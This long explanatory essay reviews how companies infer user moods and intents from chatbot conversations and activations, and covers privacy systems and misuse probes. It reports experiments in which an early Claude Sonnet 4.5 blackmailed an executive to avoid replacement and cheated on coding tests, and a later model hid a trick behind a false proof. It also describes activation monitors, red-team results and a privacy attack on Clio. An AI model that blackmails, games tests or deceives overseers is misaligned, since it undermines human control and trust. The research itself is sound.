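The model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers used a second prompt to extract what the person had written and rated only that. About 7% of all messages counted as negative, 1% as positive and 75% as neutral, and the rest were first messages. Only 0.2% were extremely negative, and even these rarely contained profanity. Searching for swear words would therefore have found very little of the dissatisfaction at Google, although people may swear more when they aren't using their employer's tool.

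Two of the researchers labelled 50 messages from each category by hand. The automatic label matched theirs in 75% of cases, with the highest agreement on negative messages (85%) and the lowest on positive ones (69%). About nine in ten of all scored messages were neutral, so the 75% from this evenly split sample doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary traffic. The human labels also describe what a message expresses, which can differ from what its writer felt.

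Users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns. In the 32 cases with both a rating and a non-neutral sentiment score, the two tended to agree. Users with more negative scores were slightly less likely to come back in the following four weeks, but the correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned.

Nam and colleagues mainly want to use the scores to find conversations worth studying. They also suggest recruiting the most satisfied or most frustrated users for interviews, which requires a score for each user, not just totals.

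### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for signs of loneliness and attachment in much larger numbers of conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers. Each is a written question, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support, that a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Five broad classifiers first check a conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence and problematic use. The other twenty are narrower, and each runs only if a related broad classifier returns "yes". This saves computation, since many conversations have little emotional content.

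The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, focusing on transcripts from Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with ChatGPT. They compared randomly chosen users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Even among some 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most people rarely triggered most classifiers. A small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations, and an average over all users would hide this group almost completely.

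To protect privacy, classifiers labeled the conversations automatically, no employee read them, and the study stored only the labels. However, OpenAI attached the labels to internal user identifiers to follow individuals over time. For each power user and classifier, the researchers calculated the daily share of conversations that triggered the classifier, then fitted a straight line to see whether that share rose or fell. They also used the identifiers to link the labels to survey answers, but not to any other data about the user. The study therefore produced a record of how individual users' emotional use of ChatGPT changed over as much as three months.

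The survey provided a rough check on the classifiers. Of the 4,076 respondents, about 400 were power users with mostly English conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers for affection and seeking support more often. Phang and colleagues nevertheless treat the results as descriptive statistics and expect the classifiers to misjudge some individual conversations.

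Long conversations are a particular source of error. In the trial described below, a conversation counted as positive for a narrow classifier if any one message triggered it. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of each other. It will then flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. The researchers tested a correction that asks how likely a random sample of K messages is to include a flagged one:

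adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of classified messages, m is the number flagged, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. If K is 10, a conversation with 100 classified messages, one of them flagged, scores 1 without the correction and 0.1 with it. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users but left the overall pattern similar.

### The four-week trial

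Platform data can't show whether ChatGPT affects people's wellbeing, so the two organisations also ran a randomised trial with participants who gave explicit consent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

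On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or outside events could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the minimum, so loneliness and dependence may have led to the extra use rather than resulted from it. At equal usage, both voice groups reported less loneliness and dependence than the text group, but this advantage faded with heavy use.

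The trial also compared the classifiers' results with participants' own reports. Participants who had described themselves as lonelier at the start triggered the classifiers more often. Those who reported more emotional dependence or problematic use did not, although two of the five broad classifiers target these problems. Reading a transcript may therefore reveal some emotional states much better than others.

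ChatGPT used more emotional language with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but users' language was not clearly more emotional. A team that scored whole conversations could therefore conclude that its users had become more emotional when it had only changed the chatbot's personality.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Activations might be a better source if the model infers something about the user's mood that a short list of questions misses. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations of 171 emotion concepts, from "afraid" to "worthless".

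They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it or using a direct synonym. The researchers ran these stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is then

v(e) = average activation for e − average activation across all emotions

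The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as their narrative style. To remove other differences unrelated to emotion, the researchers ran neutral dialogues through the model and recorded its activations. They then took the main directions of variation, enough to explain half of the total, and removed them from each vector. The reading for an emotion is how far a new activation points along that emotion's vector, which takes about as little computation as a linear probe.

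Unlike a list of swear words, the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user writes that their dog died this morning and asks what to do with its things, the "sad" vector becomes active although the user never mentions sadness. The readings also change when only a number in the message changes, as when a user reports taking a dangerous dose of Tylenol instead of a safe one. The two main dimensions along which the vectors differ correlate with human ratings of how pleasant (0.81) and how intense (0.66) the emotions are.

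But a reading may describe Claude instead of the user. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that Claude would probably answer with a different emotion from the user's, such as one from someone who finds AI frightening. They took readings at the end of each message and at the last token before Claude's reply. The two sets of readings were nearly unrelated (correlation 0.11). The later readings predicted the emotional tone of the reply better (correlation 0.87) than the earlier ones (0.59), and the "loving" vector rose at the later token in all eight cases. An operator who measured "user mood" at that token would mostly record how Claude was about to respond.

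In a further experiment, the researchers generated dialogues in which the person and the AI each had a randomly chosen emotion. They computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The four sets of vectors fell into two groups, one for whoever is currently speaking and one for the other party:

| Vectors | During the user's turn | During Claude's turn |
|---|---|---|
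| Present speaker | User's emotion | Claude's emotion |
| Other speaker | Claude's emotion | User's emotion |

The two groups of vectors are almost at right angles, so a reading on one gives little information about the other. Neither group is specific to users or to Claude, since the researchers got very similar vectors from dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude therefore has no single "user's emotion" direction that an operator could read at every token. The other-speaker vectors also seem to include how the present speaker might react, so reading them during Claude's turn mixes the user's emotion with Claude's possible reaction.

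### What a mood chart would measure

Even with the right vectors and tokens, the emotion measured may not be the user's, because the vectors track whichever emotion matters for the current passage and for predicting what comes next. In one message from the Tylenol experiment, a user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" vector rose during the user's own words, because the dose is life-threatening. A safety team might find this useful, but a mood chart would wrongly show the user as terrified.

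Other people's emotions can enter the readings in the same way. When a text describes one person as calm and another as upset, the vector for calm becomes active again once the text returns to the first person. A cheerful nurse who asks how to reassure a frightened patient could therefore produce high readings for fear.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to find a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions but might hide it or talk about something unrelated. On held-out dialogues, it identified the right emotion in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Claude may still keep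 track of a lasting state in a form that such a classifier can't detect, or look up earlier emotions through attention when needed.

A user might begin by mentioning that they have to leave their flat by May, then ask for a table of addresses and a silly birthday poem for their niece, and finally thank Claude. The vectors might show worry, then very little, then playfulness and gratitude. Their average would look mildly positive even if the user had been worried throughout. Charting only the peak would capture the worry, but it would also mark a contented novelist as desperate because of one bleak scene.

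Text classifiers have an advantage here because an operator can tell them what to ignore. OpenAI instructs its model to disregard fictional stories the user wants help with, and Google's second prompt separates the programmer's words from the error log. A vector applies the same calculation to every token, so an operator would need another system to identify which tokens express the user's own feelings, and that system would probably have to read the text.

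Emotion vectors are also harder to use than a word list for comparing releases, which Kim took to be the purpose of Claude Code's flag. A word list stays the same when the model changes, but a new model computes different activations for the same message. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied one set of vectors to Claude before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, the later version scored higher on "brooding" and "gloomy" and lower on "playful" for the same prompts. They took these readings just before the reply, where Claude's own tone dominates, so readings on the user's words may change less. A company would still have to run both versions on the same messages before attributing a change in the readings to its users.

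Even a stable detector needs known error rates. The share of sessions that a chart shows as frustrated is

share flagged = (share frustrated × detection rate) + (share not frustrated × false positive rate)

Suppose that a detector catches half of all frustrated sessions and wrongly flags 3% of the others. If the flagged share on the chart rises from 4% to 6%, the true share of frustrated sessions has tripled, from about 2% to about 6%. But the chart would look the same if no more users were frustrated and the false positive rate had risen from 3% to 5%, perhaps because more people had started writing fiction. Someone would have to check a sample of sessions regularly to tell which had happened.

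### Monitoring Claude's conduct

Anthropic's researchers propose using the vectors for a different purpose, to anticipate what Claude might do. If "desperate" or "angry" became strongly active while Claude was working, the system could examine Claude's output more closely, alert a human reviewer or alter Claude's activations to try to make its behavior calmer. The researchers stress that their findings do not show that Claude feels anything.

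Their experiments support the proposal. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the share to 72%, and strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, shifting "desperate" from strongly negative to strongly positive raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The model's written reasoning could remain composed while it cheated, with no desperation visible in the text.

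This is a better reason to read activations than measuring users' moods is. The model's activations help produce its behaviour and can contain information that never appears in its words, but they can't reveal anything about a user's mood that isn't already in the user's messages.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotions even in Claude. They might instead represent situations that people tend to describe in emotional language, such as having few options left. Peiris draws on published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. When the model tried to prove something unprovable, activation of the "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as the model presented a false proof. On Peiris's reading,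 the vectors tracked whether the model had a way forward, regardless of whether the proof was right.

Anthropic's experiments partly address this objection, since strengthening "desperate" did change Claude's behaviour. Peiris replies that the vector could be a stand-in for the situation that drives the behaviour. The published tests include no emotion readings for the episodes in which the model hid what it was doing. If the vectors stayed flat in those episodes, a monitor based on them would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. Peiris proposes applying the vectors to those episodes to check.

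If the vectors track situations, a high "sad" reading on a user's message about a bereavement means that the message describes something that usually makes people sad. The reading is often right about the writer's mood too, but it will be wrong about someone who feels relieved when a relative dies after a long illness.

A readout about Claude can also reveal something about a user, as with the English messages that Claude answered in Russian. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' test conversations, a user mixed technical terms in ways that made no sense. The "afraid" vector became active as Claude considered whether the person might be confused or have symptoms that affected their perception. An alert about Claude's "fear" would have pointed a reviewer to a possible health problem in the user.

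### Comparing readings with how users feel

The most direct test of a mood probe would be to ask users how they feel and compare their answers with its scores. No such test appears to have been published for activation probes on chat models. In the closest studies, Google checked a text classifier against human labels and a few thumbs ratings, and OpenAI compared its classifiers with questionnaires about loneliness and dependence. Anthropic tested its vectors mainly on written scenarios whose emotions the researchers had chosen.

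*Don't Ask* (2026) compares probe readings with self-reports from the models being studied. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 conversations with each model. The researchers asked the studied model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, then compared the rating with probe readings from its preceding answer. No human users took part, so the results can't show whether such probes would detect a person's mood.

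Researchers could collect suitable data as the trial by OpenAI and MIT did, by asking participants after each day's conversation how pleasant or unpleasant their emotional state was and how intense. With such reports and access to the activations, they could check whether a probe predicted people's answers better than a word list or a language model reading the same transcript. They would need to test the probe on people whose data was not used to train it, and to look separately at those who felt bad but wrote neutrally. The probe might do no better than the word list for this group.

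## Selling conversation analytics built on model features

At least one startup, Gutenberg, already offers readouts about users as a product. In an October 2025 sales post, *Interpretability as a new paradigm for data science*, the company promises to show businesses what their users like and how frustrated they are.

A business with a large store of chat transcripts can read a sample by hand, or ask a language model to rate each transcript, for instance by scoring the customer's anger from 1 to 5. Gutenberg argues that both methods are biased and expensive to scale, and that they miss patterns nobody thought to look for. It proposes running the transcripts through a model and analysing the activations, using a sparse autoencoder to look for unknown patterns and probes to measure the ones the business already cares about.

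A business can analyze its transcripts with a different model from the one its customers talked to. If it rents its chatbot over the internet, it can't see the chatbot's activations, but it can run the saved transcripts through an open model such as Llama and use that model's activations instead. The readouts then describe how Llama represents the customer, which may differ from how the chatbot did. They also come after the conversation has ended, so they can't be used to change the chatbot's answers.

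### Searching for unknown patterns

Gutenberg quotes a finding from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study of which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. In the study, sparse autoencoders produced about twice as many significant results as other methods, and used a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods based on language models.

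They first converted each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its meaning, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. They then used a regression to predict the outcome from the autoencoder's features, with a penalty that set the weights of all but 20 features to zero. GPT-4o compared texts that activated a feature strongly with texts that activated it weakly, and described the difference. One description, "asks a question directly to the reader", predicted fewer clicks.

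To test the descriptions, another model marked which held-out texts fitted each one. The table shows how many of the 20 descriptions still predicted the outcome when the regression included the other 19. It also gives the cost of the analysis for the speeches.

| Method | Headlines (clicks) | Restaurant reviews (stars) | Congressional speeches (party) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
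| NLParam (a language model labels the units of a small network) | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic (groups texts by topic) | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model for hypotheses) | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

The totals are 45 for the autoencoder and 24, 23 and 20 for the others, so "twice as many" is fair overall. But much of the lead comes from the headlines. On restaurant reviews the margin was small, and HypoGeniC's descriptions predicted the ratings slightly better. BERTopic, the oldest kind of method, also cost less than the autoencoder. More importantly for Gutenberg's pitch, the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI embedding model, not from a chat model's activations, and none of the texts were chats.

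A feature can predict the outcome well and still have a misleading description. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues prove that

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts that don't fit the description, share that don't activate the feature)

Precision and recall measure how often the description and the feature apply to the same texts. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of a company's chats, its description also fits 10%, and satisfaction is 20 percentage points lower in chats with the feature. If precision and recall are both 90%, δ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and satisfaction must be at least 9 points lower in chats the description fits. If both are 80%, δ is 0.22 and no such gap is guaranteed. A manager who sees only "customer feels patronised"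 on a chart can't tell which case applies.

An accurate description may still reflect some other difference between customers. For example, new customers might both ask more questions about billing and give lower ratings. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) therefore extends the selection step to account for variables the researcher names, which here could include account age.

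Gutenberg's post also draws on *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which did use a chat model's activations. The researchers ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features to record which features became active anywhere in the document. To compare two sets of documents, they calculated the share of documents in each set where a given feature was active, then subtracted one share from the other. A language model summarised the largest differences, and another checked them against the documents.

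In a comparison of answers from Grok-4 and nine other models to the same 1,000 prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points. The autoencoder's hypotheses described larger differences on average than a language model's, and the language model cost two to eight times as much. These comparisons concern how models write, so they give only indirect support for analysing users.

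In one test on 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language tended to appear together with features for race, gender and religion. An open-ended search of customer chats could likewise turn up sensitive traits that nobody set out to collect. It could also miss some harms. About 4,000 of the autoencoder's features had no description, possibly because Goodfire, which trained it, had removed many harmful ones.

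### What users like

Research on human preference data is closer to Gutenberg's question about which chatbot behaviours people like. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, studied seven datasets in which people chose the better of two answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two answers' embeddings, with 32 features of which about four were active for each pair. They then estimated how each feature affected the choice:

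P(first answer wins) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·x)

Here z is the feature's value, x is the difference in length between the answers, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Including x prevents a preference for long answers from looking like a preference for features that are common in long answers.

With all the features, the model reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model trained to predict the choices directly and 0.5 for guessing. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the language model's improvement over guessing. Some of the preferences would be risky to optimise for. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and visitors often chose toxic content instead. Preferences also depended on the setting. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, but raters for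 two other datasets did not.

In the same study, the researchers also used a few examples from each person to fit individual weights for subjective features, which improved predictions of that person's later choices. They suggest using such weights to give someone paragraphs instead of bullet points without changing the political slant of the answers. A company that stored the weights would have a profile of each user's tastes and would choose which features the profile included.

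Gutenberg says it applied feature search to user preferences for Jimini Health, and believes this was the first such project with a customer outside academia. *Meet Jimini* (2026), an announcement by the investor M13, describes Jimini's product, Sage, as a mental health assistant that works with patients under clinicians' supervision. To protect confidentiality, Gutenberg worked on a simulated version of the dataset and saw no real patient data. Jimini's staff then checked whether the results held up.

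According to Gutenberg, the project found "nonobvious insights" that could improve patient engagement, but the post gives no examples, numbers or comparison with another method. A search of simulated conversations can also find patterns that the simulation introduced, so the findings depend on Jimini's private check, which outsiders can't assess. Even if engagement improves, patients may not recover. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, the people who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier, although the extra use may not have been the cause.

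### Measuring known patterns

Gutenberg recommends probes for frustration and other things a business already wants to track. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue that sparse autoencoders may do worse than other tools at acting on known concepts but are especially useful for discovering unknown ones.

Gutenberg also claims that probes can match a language model's ratings with up to a million times less computation. That is plausible when the chat model has already computed the activations. The figure doesn't apply to stored transcripts, because the reader model has to process every token first, which takes about as much computation as having a model of the same size rate the text. The reduction in computation then comes from running many probes on the same activations, or from replacing a much larger model.

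One case with measured costs is Goodfire's use of probes to check messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer and technology group. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes using the probes to look for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages. The probes label each token so that software can remove only the private parts before processing the message further.

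As in Gutenberg's proposal, the activations come from a second model, in this case Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model. A sparse autoencoder turns these activations into features, which a classifier uses to label the tokens. To avoid training on customers' personal data, Goodfire trained the autoencoder on general web text and the classifier on invented messages, then tested the system on real messages. It compared the system with probes on the raw activations and with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model it had also trained for the task.

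On Rakuten's production data, the autoencoder probes missed fewer items than the other probes, whose performance dropped more sharply from invented to real messages. The autoencoder probes matched DeBERTa at finding the exact boundaries of each item but did worse when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire accepts that a specially trained model is sometimes the better choice, but argues that customers can add new probes at almost no extra cost without affecting those already running.

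The probes cost 10 times less than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times less than Claude Opus 4.1, which performed comparably. In another comparison, asking Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data gave an F1 score of 51%, while probing the same model gave 96% (F1 accounts for both missed items and false alarms). Goodfire's written account does not link these two scores to the production data.

Rakuten deployed the system. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said in the Latent Space podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that it goes through all of Rakuten's user queries every day so that Rakuten doesn't pass private information on to other companies. She added that probes on raw activations had often beaten autoencoder probes on other tasks, and attributed the Rakuten result partly to noisy data.

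Rakuten's use of the technique protects users, because the system deletes the information it detects. But a company that already runs every message through a reader model to remove phone numbers could add a probe for user frustration on the same activations with almost no extra computation. Nothing in Goodfire's account suggests that Rakuten has added one.

### Reporting only on groups

A company can also learn how people use its chatbot without scoring individual users. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio works from the text of conversations and uses no activations.

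Suppose a user called Maria asks for help with a letter to her landlord in Leeds about mould. A small version of Claude, told to leave out private details, writes a short summary such as "the user wants help complaining to a landlord". Another model converts the summary into an embedding. The k-means algorithm then groups similar summaries by assigning each one to the nearest of a set number of centres, moving each centre to the average of its members, and repeating both steps.

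Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and description, again without private details. A final model rates how well each description protects privacy and removes those that fail. The analyst might see the title "Help with housing disputes" and the size of the group, but not Maria's letter or her account.

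In a test on 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions. On almost 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

These protections depend on models following instructions, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker can defeat them. They built a local copy of Clio and added specially written conversations to the data. They could extract the medical history from up to 65% of invented medical chats, knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom. The share fell as the total number of conversations grew. A minimum group size offers little protection if an attacker wrote most of the conversations in the group.

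The risk is greater if outsiders can see the results. Annamalai and colleagues report that in August 2026 Anthropic announced a pilot that lets external researchers run studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Auditors hired for the pilot could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider attackers who add their own conversations.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a research system from Google, replace trust in the models' behaviour with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. For any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible reports,

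P(report from x is in E) ≤ e^ε · P(report from x′ is in E) + δ

Here ε and δ (unrelated to the earlier δ) are set in advance, and smaller values give stronger privacy. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, adding or removing a conversation can change the probability of any report by a factor of at most about 2.7.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise at several points. It computes the group centres with a noisy version of k-means, then adds noise to each group's size and skips groups whose noisy size is below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining group, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the description. Because that model doesn't receive the conversations, it can't repeat details from them. The total ε is the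 sum of the ε values of the noisy steps.

The guarantee covers the published descriptions, not the stored conversations, and it applies to each conversation rather than to each person. If someone has ten conversations in the data, their total ε could be ten times as large, which would raise a factor of 2.7 to about 22,000.

### What a score for each user would lose

An instruction to leave out private details would allow a frustration score of 0.91 because it contains no name, even though the account number beside it identifies the person. Each record describes one user, so the data isn't aggregated in a way that could conceal individuals, and there is no minimum group size to enforce.

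Anthropic runs Clio with fewer privacy protections for safety work. It drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff link the results to accounts. Anthropic used these runs to find and ban a network of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam. A company can count frustrated customers without the account link that tracing abuse requires.

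Differential privacy rules out an accurate score for each user, because the report would have to look almost the same whatever that user had written. It still permits accurate totals. Suppose that software reports whether a session was frustrated, but deliberately reports the opposite 27% of the time. This gives an ε of about 1 for each report, and a single flag says little about its user. If r is the share of sessions reported as frustrated, the company can estimate the true share as

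(r − 0.27) / 0.46

With a million sessions, the random error is about a tenth of a percentage point. That would be accurate enough for a chart like the one Claude Code's team draws from its frustration flags, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which customer should receive a discount. Repeated reports from the same user would gradually reveal more about that user.

### What companies are known to do

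Newer commercial tools built on model features mostly analyze the model rather than the user. Dataiku's *Introducing Kiji Inspector* describes a package that uses a sparse autoencoder to explain why an agent chose a particular tool. Developments Today's *Mechanistic interpretability is moving from research idea toward product category* reports that Goodfire's Silico lets developers inspect and influence models during training. Pebl sells insights into user behavior, but it draws them from traces, the records of what users and agents did.

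Gutenberg has since moved towards agents. On a later page, it offers feature search for agent transcripts as a developer tool and describes experiments on whether an open model's activations can substitute for a closed model's. The method is to give the open model the closed model's output and check whether, for example, a feature for deception becomes active. The company expects this to work for some features and models but not others. Using Llama's activations to infer what a closed chatbot had assumed about a customer would involve the same uncertainty.

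The documented methods of measuring moods or habits among users of the major assistants all rely on text. They include Clio, the Claude Code flag, and the classifiers that OpenAI and Google used. Providers also run probes on live activations, but the known ones are meant to detect dangerous requests. None of these accounts describes a provider logging users' age, mood or other traits from activations.

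This is weak evidence that no provider does so. The Claude Code flag became public only because a program that runs on customers' computers leaked by accident. A probe on a provider's own servers would leave nothing for customers to find.

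## Reading the user's intent: safety probes on live traffic

The probes that chat model providers are known to run on live conversations look for requests whose answers could help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems. This is the strongest case for reading activations. Such requests are rare, but answering one could do great harm, so a provider has good reason to check every exchange and stop a dangerous answer before it is complete. A probe needs little enough computation to do both. But a probe that detects a dangerous request also produces information about the person who made it.

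### Screening every exchange

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were language models that read every prompt to Claude and every answer. Anthropic trained them on artificial conversations based on written rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

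*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens every exchange with a probe and sends only the suspicious ones to a language model. While Claude writes, a linear probe scores each token from the activations of all layers. The software keeps a running average of these scores, so a single odd word can't trigger an alarm. If the average crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which reads the question and answer together. The software combines Haiku's score with the probe's and stops the answer if the result is too high. Escalation does not interrupt the user, so Anthropic can escalate exchanges on weak signs.

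Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated.

The table compares the system with its predecessors. Anthropic asked red-teamers to break the safeguards by finding attacks that produced detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions.

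| System | Added computation (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One language model reads every exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The probe reduced the added computation more than 40-fold compared with having a language model read every exchange. The security result is encouraging but imprecise, since it rests on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, including any exchanges it was right to flag, although Anthropic describes it as refusals of harmless queries. Neither account gives the number of correctly flagged exchanges.

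The labels for training cover entire exchanges, which creates a problem. A harmful exchange may open with a polite greeting, and so do many harmless ones. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to find the greeting somewhat suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token t by the probe's own score there:

loss = Σ wₜ · error(y, sigmoid(zₜ))

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

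Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ controls how much more weight high scores get than low ones. A greeting with a low score gets almost no weight, so the probe can score it as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training lowers it.

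On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe therefore adds information in practice, although a better text classifier might find the same signs. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so scientists depend more than most users on the second reading.

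### Long prompts and difficult harmless ones

A probe that works on short messages can fail on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with probes for cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, but the error rates they report come from test sets, not live traffic. The probes they studied score only what the user sends, not Gemini's answers.

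A plain linear probe can average its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose that a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 10 per token and sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, where every other token scores −1. The average is still about −1, as it would be without the request. The researchers instead selected a design that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

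| Test | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
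| Attacks in longer conversations missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The selected probe handled long prompts well despite being trained only on shorter ones. Training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much. However, using the highest score makes every additional window another chance for a false alarm. One variant that relied on single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Conversations with several messages remained difficult for all three methods, and the selected probe missed 42% of attacks in an automated red-teaming test.

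The choice of threshold affects who gets wrongly flagged. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. This is sensible for a service that most people don't use for security work, but it shifts false alarms toward people who study or work in computer security. The selected probe flagged harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts.

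The researchers also combined the probe with a language model, though not in the way Anthropic did. Prompts with very low scores pass, the probe flags those with very high scores without a second check, and the language model decides the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide.

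### Telling the request from the reply

A user might ask for help breaking into a neighbour's router, and the model might decline and explain how to secure the user's own. A single label for the exchange can't record that the request was harmful and the reply harmless. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) therefore label smaller pieces of each exchange. Their Iris Cyber Probe reads the activations of a 501-billion-parameter Beam model, developed by their employer, Reflection AI.

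The data consists mostly of rollouts, each a complete run of a model on a task or conversation, including its tool calls. A language model divides each rollout into chunks, such as one request, one action or one explanation. For each chunk, a model then answers a fixed series of questions about Reflection AI's policy, using only the conversation up to that point. If the answers could support either label, harmful or not harmful, the chunk stays unlabelled. This produced about a million labelled training chunks, 22% of them harmful.

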